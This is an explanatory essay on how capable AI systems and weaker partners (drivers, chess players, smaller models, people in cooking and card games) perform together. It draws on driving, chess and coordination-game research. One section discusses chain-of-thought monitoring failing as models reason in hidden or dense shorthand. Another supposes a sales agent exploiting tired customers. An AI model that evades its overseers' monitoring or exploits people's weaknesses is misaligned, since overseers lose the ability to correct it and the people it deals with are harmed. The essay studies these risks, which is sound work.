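# Why mixed-skill interaction matters for AI safety

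## What mixed-skill interaction is

Mixed-skill interaction occurs when a capable AI system and a much less capable agent act on the same task and the result depends on both. The less capable agent may be a person, a simple rule, an older program or a smaller AI model. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, argue that superhuman performance alone does not prepare a system for this, because the system also has to allow for its partner's poor choices and peculiar habits. This matters for AI safety because the people who supervise, correct or take over from AI systems will often be worse at the task than the systems are.

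Here, a "weaker" partner is an agent that chooses worse actions than the AI does on the task at hand, however skilled it is at other tasks.

### Three cases

A car with Level 3 automation does all of the driving, but only under set conditions, and a person in the car stays ready to take over when prompted. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, gives this standard definition. Until prompted, the person may be watching a video. When the car meets a situation outside its conditions, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has a limited number of seconds (the time budget) before the system disengages.

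Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking back control from automated vehicles. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis they cite, of 520 takeovers, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers need far longer than the mean. Experimenters commonly allow 7 seconds, which some of the reviewed research suggests is too short for most drivers on real roads. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

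The driver is a weaker partner for a few seconds, during the handoff from the car. Under the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Yet a Level 3 car hands over control in situations it cannot handle, where an alert driver might well do better than the car. But the driver is not yet alert during the handoff, so even a competent person drives poorly.

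China's first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 autonomous driving takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, 2026).

Chess is an example without this kind of time pressure. A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and recommends a move, and engines now far outplay the best humans. Players routinely adopt an engine's move and then, as Hamade and colleagues note, find that they cannot follow it up. This happens because the engine's score for a position, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), holds only if both sides go on to play the best moves available.

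Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how likely a player is to stay on that path. Let Δ be the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and let Δ₀ describe the player's eyesight for such gaps, with a small Δ₀ meaning sharp eyes. The player finds the best move with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

and the chance of getting through a whole line is the product of these probabilities over its half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one side). The player has to foresee the opponent's best replies too, so those count as well. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. Suppose that the best move is better by half a pawn at each of eight successive half-moves. The formula then gives an expert about a 95% chance of finding the whole line and a beginner about 2%. The engine would show both players the same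 score.

Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that the engine's lines often exceed what most players can process. However, he represented beginners with values of Δ₀ instead of observing real ones play, and the formula considers only the two best moves in each position.

The last case involves no human. Developers who build on language models often divide work between models by price. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, a large model commonly breaks a job into parts and delegates them to smaller ones. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a job. Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for each fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 started each task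 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 finished it.

| Who did the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 54.6% |
| Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% |
| Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 without the record of Opus's steps | 60.9% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 75.8% |

These figures average over seven switch points, with one run per task in each setting. In the third row, Haiku still had every file that Opus had edited, but the researchers had deleted the record of how Opus produced those edits, and nearly half of the benefit was lost. With a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Luna, the handoff preserved 79% of the stronger model's advantage when Luna received the full record and 53% when it did not.

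A weaker model can also hurt a stronger one's performance. When Haiku began and Opus took over with Haiku's full record, the pair solved 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 79.2% for Opus alone on the same tasks. Ganz and colleagues found that Opus did somewhat better when they deleted Haiku's record and kept only its edits.

### Three ways of being weaker

A cooking game helps distinguish the kinds of weakness. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points.

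Some weakness comes from plain mistakes. For example, a cook might fetch a plate when the pair would finish sooner if she put an onion in the pot and let her partner serve. Her choice lowers the score even if her partner plays perfectly.

Partners can also differ in style or taste, which is separate from skill. One of the kitchens is a ring, and the cooks can go round it clockwise or anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks keep to it. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained only with other AI agents usually kept to one direction for a given part of the job, while people had no such preference, and the two kept colliding until the person gave way. Neither partner was playing badly by their own standards. Such habits are conventions, which are arbitrary and useful only when both partners share them. A partner who follows an unfamiliar convention looks unskilled, and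 affects the joint task in much the same way as an unskilled partner would.

Other partners lack the computation to follow a plan, either because they can't search deeply enough or because they need more time. Barthelemy's beginner may judge many single moves correctly and still lose track of an eight-step line. A driver who needs twelve seconds to decide may choose well once he has had them. A plan with obvious next steps would suit such partners even if it were slightly worse in theory.

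The three often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, an AI that leaves a wide margin for blunders can still collide with a partner who prefers the other direction.

Mixed-skill interaction does not require a human. Hamade and colleagues limited Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, to searching 25 positions per move, compared with 1,500 for the strong engines in their experiments. They tuned it to match the strength of Maia 1100, a neural network that imitates people at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. This made it about as weak as those people, and it could not look far ahead. Its moves also bore little resemblance to those of any other program in the study.

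That last difference affected the results. In a form of chess in which a coin toss decides which teammate moves, a strong program designed around Maia scored 66.5% with Maia as its partner and 44% with the weakened Stockfish, which was as strong as Maia. In each case, the opposing team was a standard superhuman engine with the same kind of partner.

Strength is also a poor guide to style among stronger programs. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that one version of the chess engine Leela chose the same move as a human player 40% of the time, whether the human was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Making an engine weaker therefore does not necessarily make it play like a weak human.

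### How an AI learns to act beside others

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number given to a learning system to show how well it is doing, such as the 20 points for a soup. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and gradually changes its policy to collect more total reward.

In a two-agent task, the learner needs another agent to practise with. The easiest choice is a copy of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and the video game StarCraft. It trains a policy to suit a partner or opponent much like itself.

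A best response is the policy that scores highest given what the other agents will actually do, so it depends on who those agents are. For example, the best way to cook beside an expert may be a bad way to cook beside a novice.

Training a best response to people requires either many patient people or a substitute for them. Behaviour cloning provides a substitute by training a program on recorded play to predict what a person would do next in each situation. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained clones on them, and then used reinforcement learning to train an AI with a clone as the second cook. The clones were crude and sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move. An AI trained this way is a best response to people only to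 the extent that the clone imitates them accurately.

How much an AI needs to predict the other player accurately depends on the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the AI takes a branch worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, it takes a branch worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. The AI misjudges the other player in both games, but the error hurts its score only in the common-payoff game. Much real work falls between the two types, but helping a person with a task is close to a common-payoff game.

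### What a fixed objective takes for granted

Most of the systems described so far optimise a fixed objective. Designers write down a reward before training starts, and training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total. For two agents, the search is for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ R(s, a, b) ],

where s is the situation at each step, a is the AI's action under π, b is the other agent's action, R is the reward, and E denotes the average over everything that chance might bring. The designers supply R. They also supply, often with less thought, whatever agent produces b during training.

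The formula therefore implicitly assumes that a higher total reward is what people want and that the other agents will act as they did in training. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

There is little doubt about the reward in the cooking game, since the aim is to deliver soup. But agents trained by self-play did much worse with human partners than with copies of themselves. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training and use a distributional shift. Training with a good clone of a human player reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, because real people also change as they play. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to step out of the way of an agent that did not give way, which their clones could not do.

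Driving shows the opposite failure, in which a system could predict its driver perfectly but maximise the wrong score. Some researchers score a takeover by how close the car comes to a collision. Others, whom Liang and colleagues cite, object that drivers often get a good score by braking abruptly, which is unnatural and uncomfortable.

There are four competing views on how designers should handle mixed-skill interaction. The first is that they must train an AI with realistic models of the imperfect partners it will meet. The second is that training across a wide enough range of situations and partners is sufficient, without a special model of the weaker partner. The third is that the AI should treat its goal as partly unknown and learn about it from what people do. The fourth is that once an AI performs better alone, the weaker partner should no longer share the task.

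## How a gap in skill can cause harm

A strong AI and a weak partner can do badly together without harming anyone: the soup arrives late, or they lose a game of chess. The safety argument requires more than that. It requires a route by which the gap in skill itself hurts somebody, and there are at least four:

- The AI leaves its partner in a situation that the partner cannot handle.
- The partner cannot follow what the AI is doing and so cannot correct it.
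- The AI misreads the partner's mistakes as wishes.
- The AI profits from the partner's weakness.

A gap in skill can cause harm even when an AI pursues exactly the same goal as its partner and explains every step. For example, the AI might hand over control too late.

### The AI leaves a situation its partner cannot handle

Road traffic is the best-documented case, because US regulators require the operators of automated cars to report their crashes. The weaker partners are the people driving the surrounding cars and the people behind the wheel of automated cars that still need a driver.

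In an early study, Eric Teoh and David Kidd (2017) compared cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, with human-driven cars. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) reproduces their figures. In Mountain View, California, Google's cars had 2.19 crashes per million miles that were serious enough for a police report, and human drivers had 6.06. Google's rate was 64% lower, but its uncertainty interval (0.44 to 6.39) included the human rate. However, other drivers rear-ended Google's cars 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 times for human-driven cars.

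Together, the two results suggest that the car drives well but is hard for other people to predict. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites Teoh and Kidd for the claim that a driving policy can outperform the driver it assists and still be unsafe if that driver cannot anticipate it. The crash counts are weak support for this claim. Goodall objects that Teoh and Kidd took their figure for human rear-end crashes from a study with a disproportionate number of young and older drivers, and did not weight it to match the driving population. The counts also involve strangers in other cars rather than a driver whom the system assists.

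Early evidence suggests that automated cars and human drivers mispredict each other. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit et al., 2016) examined twelve accidents that companies had reported. The automated car was at fault in one, because it wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. In most of the cases where the other driver was at fault, that driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. After a crash, Google corrected its cars' predictions by making them assume that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield, according to the World Economic Forum's *How safe are robot drivers?* (2016).

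Goodall repeated the rear-end comparison with the human drivers weighted by age, and included every company that tested in California between October 2014 and March 2020. Other drivers hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles. The rate for human-driven cars was 3.6, based on the same study of more than 3,500 volunteers recorded in their own vehicles. The gap narrowed when he compared similar streets. The human-driven rate in business and industrial districts was 7.6, and Waymo's rate in Mountain View was 10.4, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. General Motors' Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6.

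The test cars were more likely to get hit when they were standing still than when they were moving. Goodall therefore thinks that where and when they stopped at junctions is a more likely cause than hard braking. For example, an automated car might be waiting to join a road, with another car behind it, when a gap opens that most people would take. The driver behind glances at the traffic, assumes the automated car has gone, and pulls forward into the back of it. The automated car has broken no rule, but its caution has contributed to a crash because the driver behind expected it to behave like a person.

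Automated cars do better in more recent data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, from 2021 to 2024, with human driving in the same areas and years. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the interval for the second figure (from 65% less to 3% more) just includes no difference.

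| How often other drivers hit a car from behind, per million miles | Automated | Human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cars, in the 2017 comparison | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| All companies testing in California, 2014–2020 | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| Waymo's driverless cars, 2021–2024, police-reportable crashes only | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The figures in the bottom row are low because they leave out minor bumps, so only the comparison within each row is very informative. The human figure in the top row is not weighted by age.

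Teoh and colleagues relied on operators' written narratives to decide who had struck whom, and these can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the narratives. It identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact indicated that it was. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points, and the result still favoured the automated cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, across all companies, the automated car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it. For human-driven cars, the ratio is one to one.

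Jang considered whether abrupt braking might distort this ratio by causing more people to hit the automated cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, automated cars were stationary at impact 65% of the time and human-driven cars 6%. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary less often than human-driven cars (52% against 65%), so Jang concludes that the data do not show this bias there. But a car that brakes hard and gets hit before it stops counts as moving, so this check could easily miss abrupt braking.

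Peer-reviewed evidence supports the lower crash rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study from Waymo, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. None of the eleven crash types they examined was significantly more common than among human drivers.

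According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 causing injuries compared with about 169 expected for human drivers. On Waymo's figures, these collisions make up almost half of its injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Other drivers may still misjudge the cars, but we would expect this pattern even if they didn't, because a car can do little to stop someone else from hitting it.

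Even if unpredictable driving caused all 88, Waymo would still have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash data are therefore poor evidence that a better driver makes the roads more dangerous. However, to match police records, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something hits the Waymo. It leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a third vehicle.

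Unlike driverless cars, some automated cars rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations at the limits of what they could handle. In the tests where the cars left their lanes, one car's takeover alert came an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand, and the other's came 0.47 seconds beforehand. An average driver reacts in about 2.7 seconds, so the car would spend about two seconds outside its lane before anyone steered it. At 100 km/h, it would cover about 60 metres in that time.

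An earlier warning helps, but the best length depends on what the driver has to do with it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that drivers in earlier work reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. In another experiment it reviews, drivers understood the situation around them best with 16 to 30 seconds. A quick reaction is therefore a poor guide to whether the driver is ready. Liang and colleagues found that urgency speeds drivers up, while mentally demanding side tasks tend to slow them down.

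Drivers also need time to regain control after they react. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people in a driving simulator took 3.12 seconds to react on average, regardless of how closely they were following the car ahead, but the following distance affected how long they then needed to regain control. Liang and colleagues warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. All of these studies measure time rather than injuries, so they establish that drivers often have too little time, but not how many people are hurt as a result.

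The evidence is thin where the weaker partner is an algorithm. Jiao and colleagues provide one careful measurement, in competition mathematics. They took two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained one, the senior, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They left the other, the junior, unchanged. The two models then took turns writing one step of a solution until they had an answer. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The pair kept 94.3% of the senior's solo score.

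In one solution, the senior repeatedly guessed at an intermediate value before finding that it cancelled out. A junior that took over during the guessing could get stuck, because it would have to work out for itself that the value was irrelevant. However, the average loss is small, some of it may come from the junior's ordinary errors, and a wrong answer in a mathematics test harms nobody.

This kind of harm would matter at large scale only if AI systems frequently handed over, at difficult moments, to partners who cannot refuse, and if the damage exceeded what the AI prevents while it is in control. On the roads, that depends on how many cars keep a human driver in reserve and whether anyone would notice the harm. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, said that current data collection is not good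 enough to continuously monitor a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

### The partner cannot follow the AI and so cannot correct it

A supervisor has to notice an error before correcting it. The usual way to notice a language model's errors is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI trains its models on the results of this reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the text itself, so that the models have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it.

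Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and he gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They have also become much more capable without writing any reasoning down. He thinks these problems may be solvable, and suggests combining the written reasoning with monitors that have access to a network's internals.

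Pachocki's essay contains what a well-placed insider believes, but no figures that would let a reader check how fast the method is failing. It also includes no test of a weaker partner. Jiao and colleagues cite it for the claim that a model's behaviour becomes harder to interpret as its capability grows, but Pachocki's remark is about the results of large training runs, which he regards as experiments. Much of the problem he describes does not come from a gap in skill, because if a model reasons without writing anything down, even a reader as clever as the model would have nothing to read.

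A skill gap would matter more where the text exists but only a strong reader can use it. Jiao and colleagues give the example of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that planned in its own shorthand while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, describes this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In one test setup, Astra could choose notes to carry forward through a game. It wrote down object positions, rules and plans in a compact, code-like form. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another lists the turn number, followed by the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it is facing. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

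ARC Prize did not test whether people could follow the notes or continue a game from them. Its staff could explain the examples in ordinary words, and someone who knew the game might learn the notation quickly. A terse list of moves may even be easier to check than a page of prose. People can also solve all the games, so a supervisor could spot a bad move without reading the notes. The shorthand is evidence that a capable model can drift away from ordinary language, but it is little evidence of whether the drift stops people from correcting the model.

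The scores are more worrying than the shorthand because they give developers a reason to choose a system that leaves more of its reasoning hidden. Astra's best result with only its visible notes was 62.7%. When it could also keep its internal reasoning state between requests, which ARC Prize cannot see, its best result was 99.9%, at a lower cost.

Reasoning that people cannot follow becomes a large-scale danger only if safety still depends on people catching errors. It still did at OpenAI in mid-2026, when people intervened at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed (Fortune, 2026). Some of those interventions may have been routine, such as granting a permission, so the figure is not a count of corrected mistakes. The errors would also have to escape other checks. A computer can verify a formal proof that no human understands, but there is no comparable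 test for a research plan or a decision about whom to trust with a password.

### The AI misreads its partner or profits from it

An AI that learns what people want by watching them can mistake an error for a preference. If a novice cook keeps fetching plates too early, the AI may conclude that she likes having plates and bring her more. This would matter at large scale if AI systems acted on such guesses without asking and if people's errors tended in the same direction, since random slips would mostly cancel out over many observations.

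An AI can also recognise a mistake correctly and take advantage of it. An AI sales agent might learn that tired customers accept worse prices, and prolong negotiations until they tire. For this to cause widespread harm, the AI's reward would have to rise when its partner loses, which cannot happen in a common-payoff game. The same system would also have to deal with many people who don't notice or have nowhere else to go.

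## The view that AI must be trained for imperfect partners

Programs trained by self-play beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, even though they never play against people in training. Carroll and colleagues find this puzzling, because learning systems usually do badly in situations that differ from their training. They explain that in a competitive game, an opponent who plays worse than the program's training opponents can only help it. They argue that this is no longer true when both players share a reward, so designers who want an AI to help people should train it with realistic models of people, including their mistakes.

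### Two small games

The two games described earlier show how this works. In the zero-sum game, the AI assumes that the human will choose the reply that is worst for it, so it takes the branch that guarantees 3 points. The human's mistake raises its score to 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI takes the branch that can give both players 8 points and relies on the human to complete the plan, so the human's mistake leaves both with 1.

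In both games, the AI assumed the other player would play perfectly. In the zero-sum game, this guaranteed the AI a score of at least 3, because any other reply could only raise its score. In the common-payoff game, the AI could score at most 8, because any other reply could only lower the score.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the general argument in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In balanced two-player zero-sum games, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. In cooperative games, self-play does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people, even with unlimited computing power, because there may be endless workable conventions and people use only a few of them. Their clearest example is that agents developing a way of communicating from scratch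 would almost certainly not arrive at English.

The two games do not settle how bad a partner has to be before the AI should change its plan, because the AI has no safe alternative. Suppose we add one to the common-payoff game: an invented third branch that pays both players 5 whatever the human does. If the human errs on the risky branch with probability e, that branch pays on average

8(1 − e) + 1 × e = 8 − 7e.

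The risky branch yields more on average than the safe branch's 5 only when the partner's error rate, e, is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the partner errs 10% of the time, the risky branch yields 7.3 and the AI should take it, but if the partner errs 60% of the time, it yields 3.8 and the AI should play safe. An AI trained by self-play practises with a copy of itself that rarely errs, so it learns to take the risky branch with everyone.

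The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument, because the risky branch is still the right choice even with a partner who errs a third of the time. Assuming a perfect partner does harm only if mistakes are common enough, or harmful enough, to change which plan is best. If a mistake lost both players 20 points instead of leaving them with 1, the error rate above which the risky branch is the wrong choice would fall to about 11%. Underestimating the partner also does harm. An AI that expects errors 60% of the time from someone who errs 10% of the time gives up 2.3 points per game.

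### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked* to find out whether the mismatch matters in practice. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing. A soup takes 20 time steps to cook, and a trial lasts 400.

They designed five kitchens with different coordination problems.

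| Kitchen | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different part of the job |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter works better than carrying them around it |

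The human data came from people recruited online to play in pairs. The researchers excluded games that scored below roughly what one person could have scored alone, which left between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. The experiment therefore covers ordinary players rather than the very worst.

They then split the games for each kitchen into two halves and trained a separate clone on each. One clone was available as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a person at test time, so an AI could not score well merely by learning the quirks of its training partner. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves did about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did much worse.

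The AI cooks fell into three groups:

- Some had no information about people. One learned by self-play. Another learned in a population of three agents, in which the worst performer was regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best. A third was a planner that computed the best joint plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every step.
- Others used the training clone. One learned by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner, one planned around the clone's predicted moves, and one was simply the clone itself.
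- The "gold standard" agents trained with, or planned around, the proxy human that they would later meet in the test.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the proxy human, they struggled to score as well as the plain clone, which only imitates people. The agent that had trained beside the training clone did much better and came closer to the gold standard. It was also more flexible: in the ring kitchen, it kept to the shorter route when fetching soup but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

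Planning was feasible in only two kitchens. The planner that assumed a perfect partner did badly with the proxy human, largely because it expected efficient movement and human play is much slower. When it could see exactly what the proxy human would do, its score rose sharply.

However, the planner did badly when it planned around the *training* clone, which came from the same kind of data in the same kitchen but was not its actual partner. The planner and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the trial and earned little or nothing. This was partly an artefact, because the researchers had removed all randomness from the cooks' choices to make planning manageable, so nothing broke the loop. Still, it shows that a slightly wrong partner model can do great damage when an AI relies on it completely. The reinforcement learner did better with the same wrong model, perhaps because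 its training partner sometimes acted at random.

The last test used 60 real people. Each played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy human. The clones predicted real people less well than they predicted the proxy, and people could work out how to get good results from a strange partner.

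The researchers also excluded 41 games. In many of them, people ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). The evidence from real people therefore favours the view, but not overwhelmingly.

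The clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so Carroll and colleagues consider whether it helped by exposing the AI to more situations rather than by resembling a person. They doubt this, because the population-trained agent should then have been more robust too, and it still failed. But its population of three agents with the same network design was not very varied, and a larger range of partners or kitchens might have done better.

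### Is the human simply a bad player?

The human's poor cooking cannot be the whole explanation for the drop in scores, because the gold-standard agent scored far better than the self-play agent in the same kitchens with the same proxy human. The gold-standard agent differed from the clone-trained agent only in having practised with that proxy.

The comparison divides the loss into two parts. Even the gold-standard agent scored lower with the proxy human than self-play agents scored with each other. The human's weakness explains at least part of this gap, and training the AI cannot remove that weakness, so the objection is right about some of the loss. The remaining gap, between the gold-standard agent and the self-play agent with the same human, comes from the AI's lack of preparation.

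The gold standard, however, relies on unlimited practice with the exact person the AI will work with, which no designer can provide. It shows that a better partner for this human exists, but not that a clone made from six to nine games is enough to find one.

### Invented hints in Hanabi

Overcooked partners can see what the other is doing. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on messages. There are 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team has to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The third wrongly played card ends the game, and a perfect score is 25.

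A hint such as "these two are red" seldom settles what to do, so people read more into it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much more. For each card someone played, it calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and compared these chances with the actual results. In 425 games from hanab.live, a site whose players publish and study conventions, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted. Players got much of a hint's meaning from which hint their partner chose and when.

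Agents trained together also develop conventions, but not ones a person would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Such a code works perfectly between copies of an agent but can be useless with anyone else. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired with each other.

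*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collects published scores for several learned agents. Testing conditions varied between studies, so small differences in score mean little.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, trained by self-play | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
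| Other-Play, designed for unfamiliar partners | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The middle row is the most informative, because the agent did well with unfamiliar machines but badly with people. Training an agent to work well with other AI systems is evidently not enough to make it work well with people. Other-Play discourages conventions that rest on arbitrary choices, such as which colour serves as a signal, but assumes that the partner has been trained to avoid them too. Some Other-Play agents still used colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

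Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 29 people played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. After Other-Play had ignored several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. A different player, one of the experienced ones, scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot.

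This experiment shows that a person may give up on a partner whose moves make no sense, even when the team is scoring well. That would be a serious failure if the person were there to supervise. The experiment is weak evidence that self-play fails with humans, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The learned agent scored no worse, and neither agent had trained with a model of a person.

Fukushima and colleagues provide better evidence that an AI's choice of hints affects how often people go wrong. They reanalysed 2,040 games between people and three older programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what the person would take them to mean. The third, Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three programs. Based on the hints' literal content alone, between 38% and 41% of the cards people played should have failed. With Outer, 34.4% failed,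 compared with 14.4% for the best of the three. The contrast with Outer also held when the same person had played with different programs. However, two participants made more than half of the plays.

### Hanabi in 2025 and 2026

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces artificial substitutes for human players, because experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. The researchers trained agents to imitate human play using more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them with reinforcement learning while penalising departures from human play. Other researchers can test their own agents with these human proxies, but receive only 1,858 two-player games to train on.

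| Agent paired with the human proxies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another human proxy | 22.76 |
| Trained with a clone of the full set of games | 22.59 |
| Off-Belief Learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| Trained with a clone of the 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of human conventions | 9.91 |

These scores allow a more precise answer to the "bad player" objection than the Overcooked results did. With the same partners, the self-play agent scored 10.16 and a well-prepared agent scored 22.59. The partners' limitations can therefore explain at most 2.4 of the points missing from a perfect score. The self-play agent lost another 12.4 points because it was unprepared.

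But the human proxies are good players. The people in the released games averaged 23.37 points. The self-play agent failed with the proxies because it did not share their conventions, so the result is weak evidence about how AI does with partners who blunder or cannot plan ahead. The chess programs that Hamade and colleagues trained to play with weak teammates test this more directly.

The table also includes a result that counts against this view. An agent trained with Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games, beat the agent trained with a clone built from the smaller set of human games. At its first level, Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to take its partner's past moves at face value. At each later level, the agent interprets those moves as if an agent from the previous level had made them. This prevents agents from developing private codes. Training with a model of human partners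 still produced the best result, but only when that model was built from a very large amount of data.

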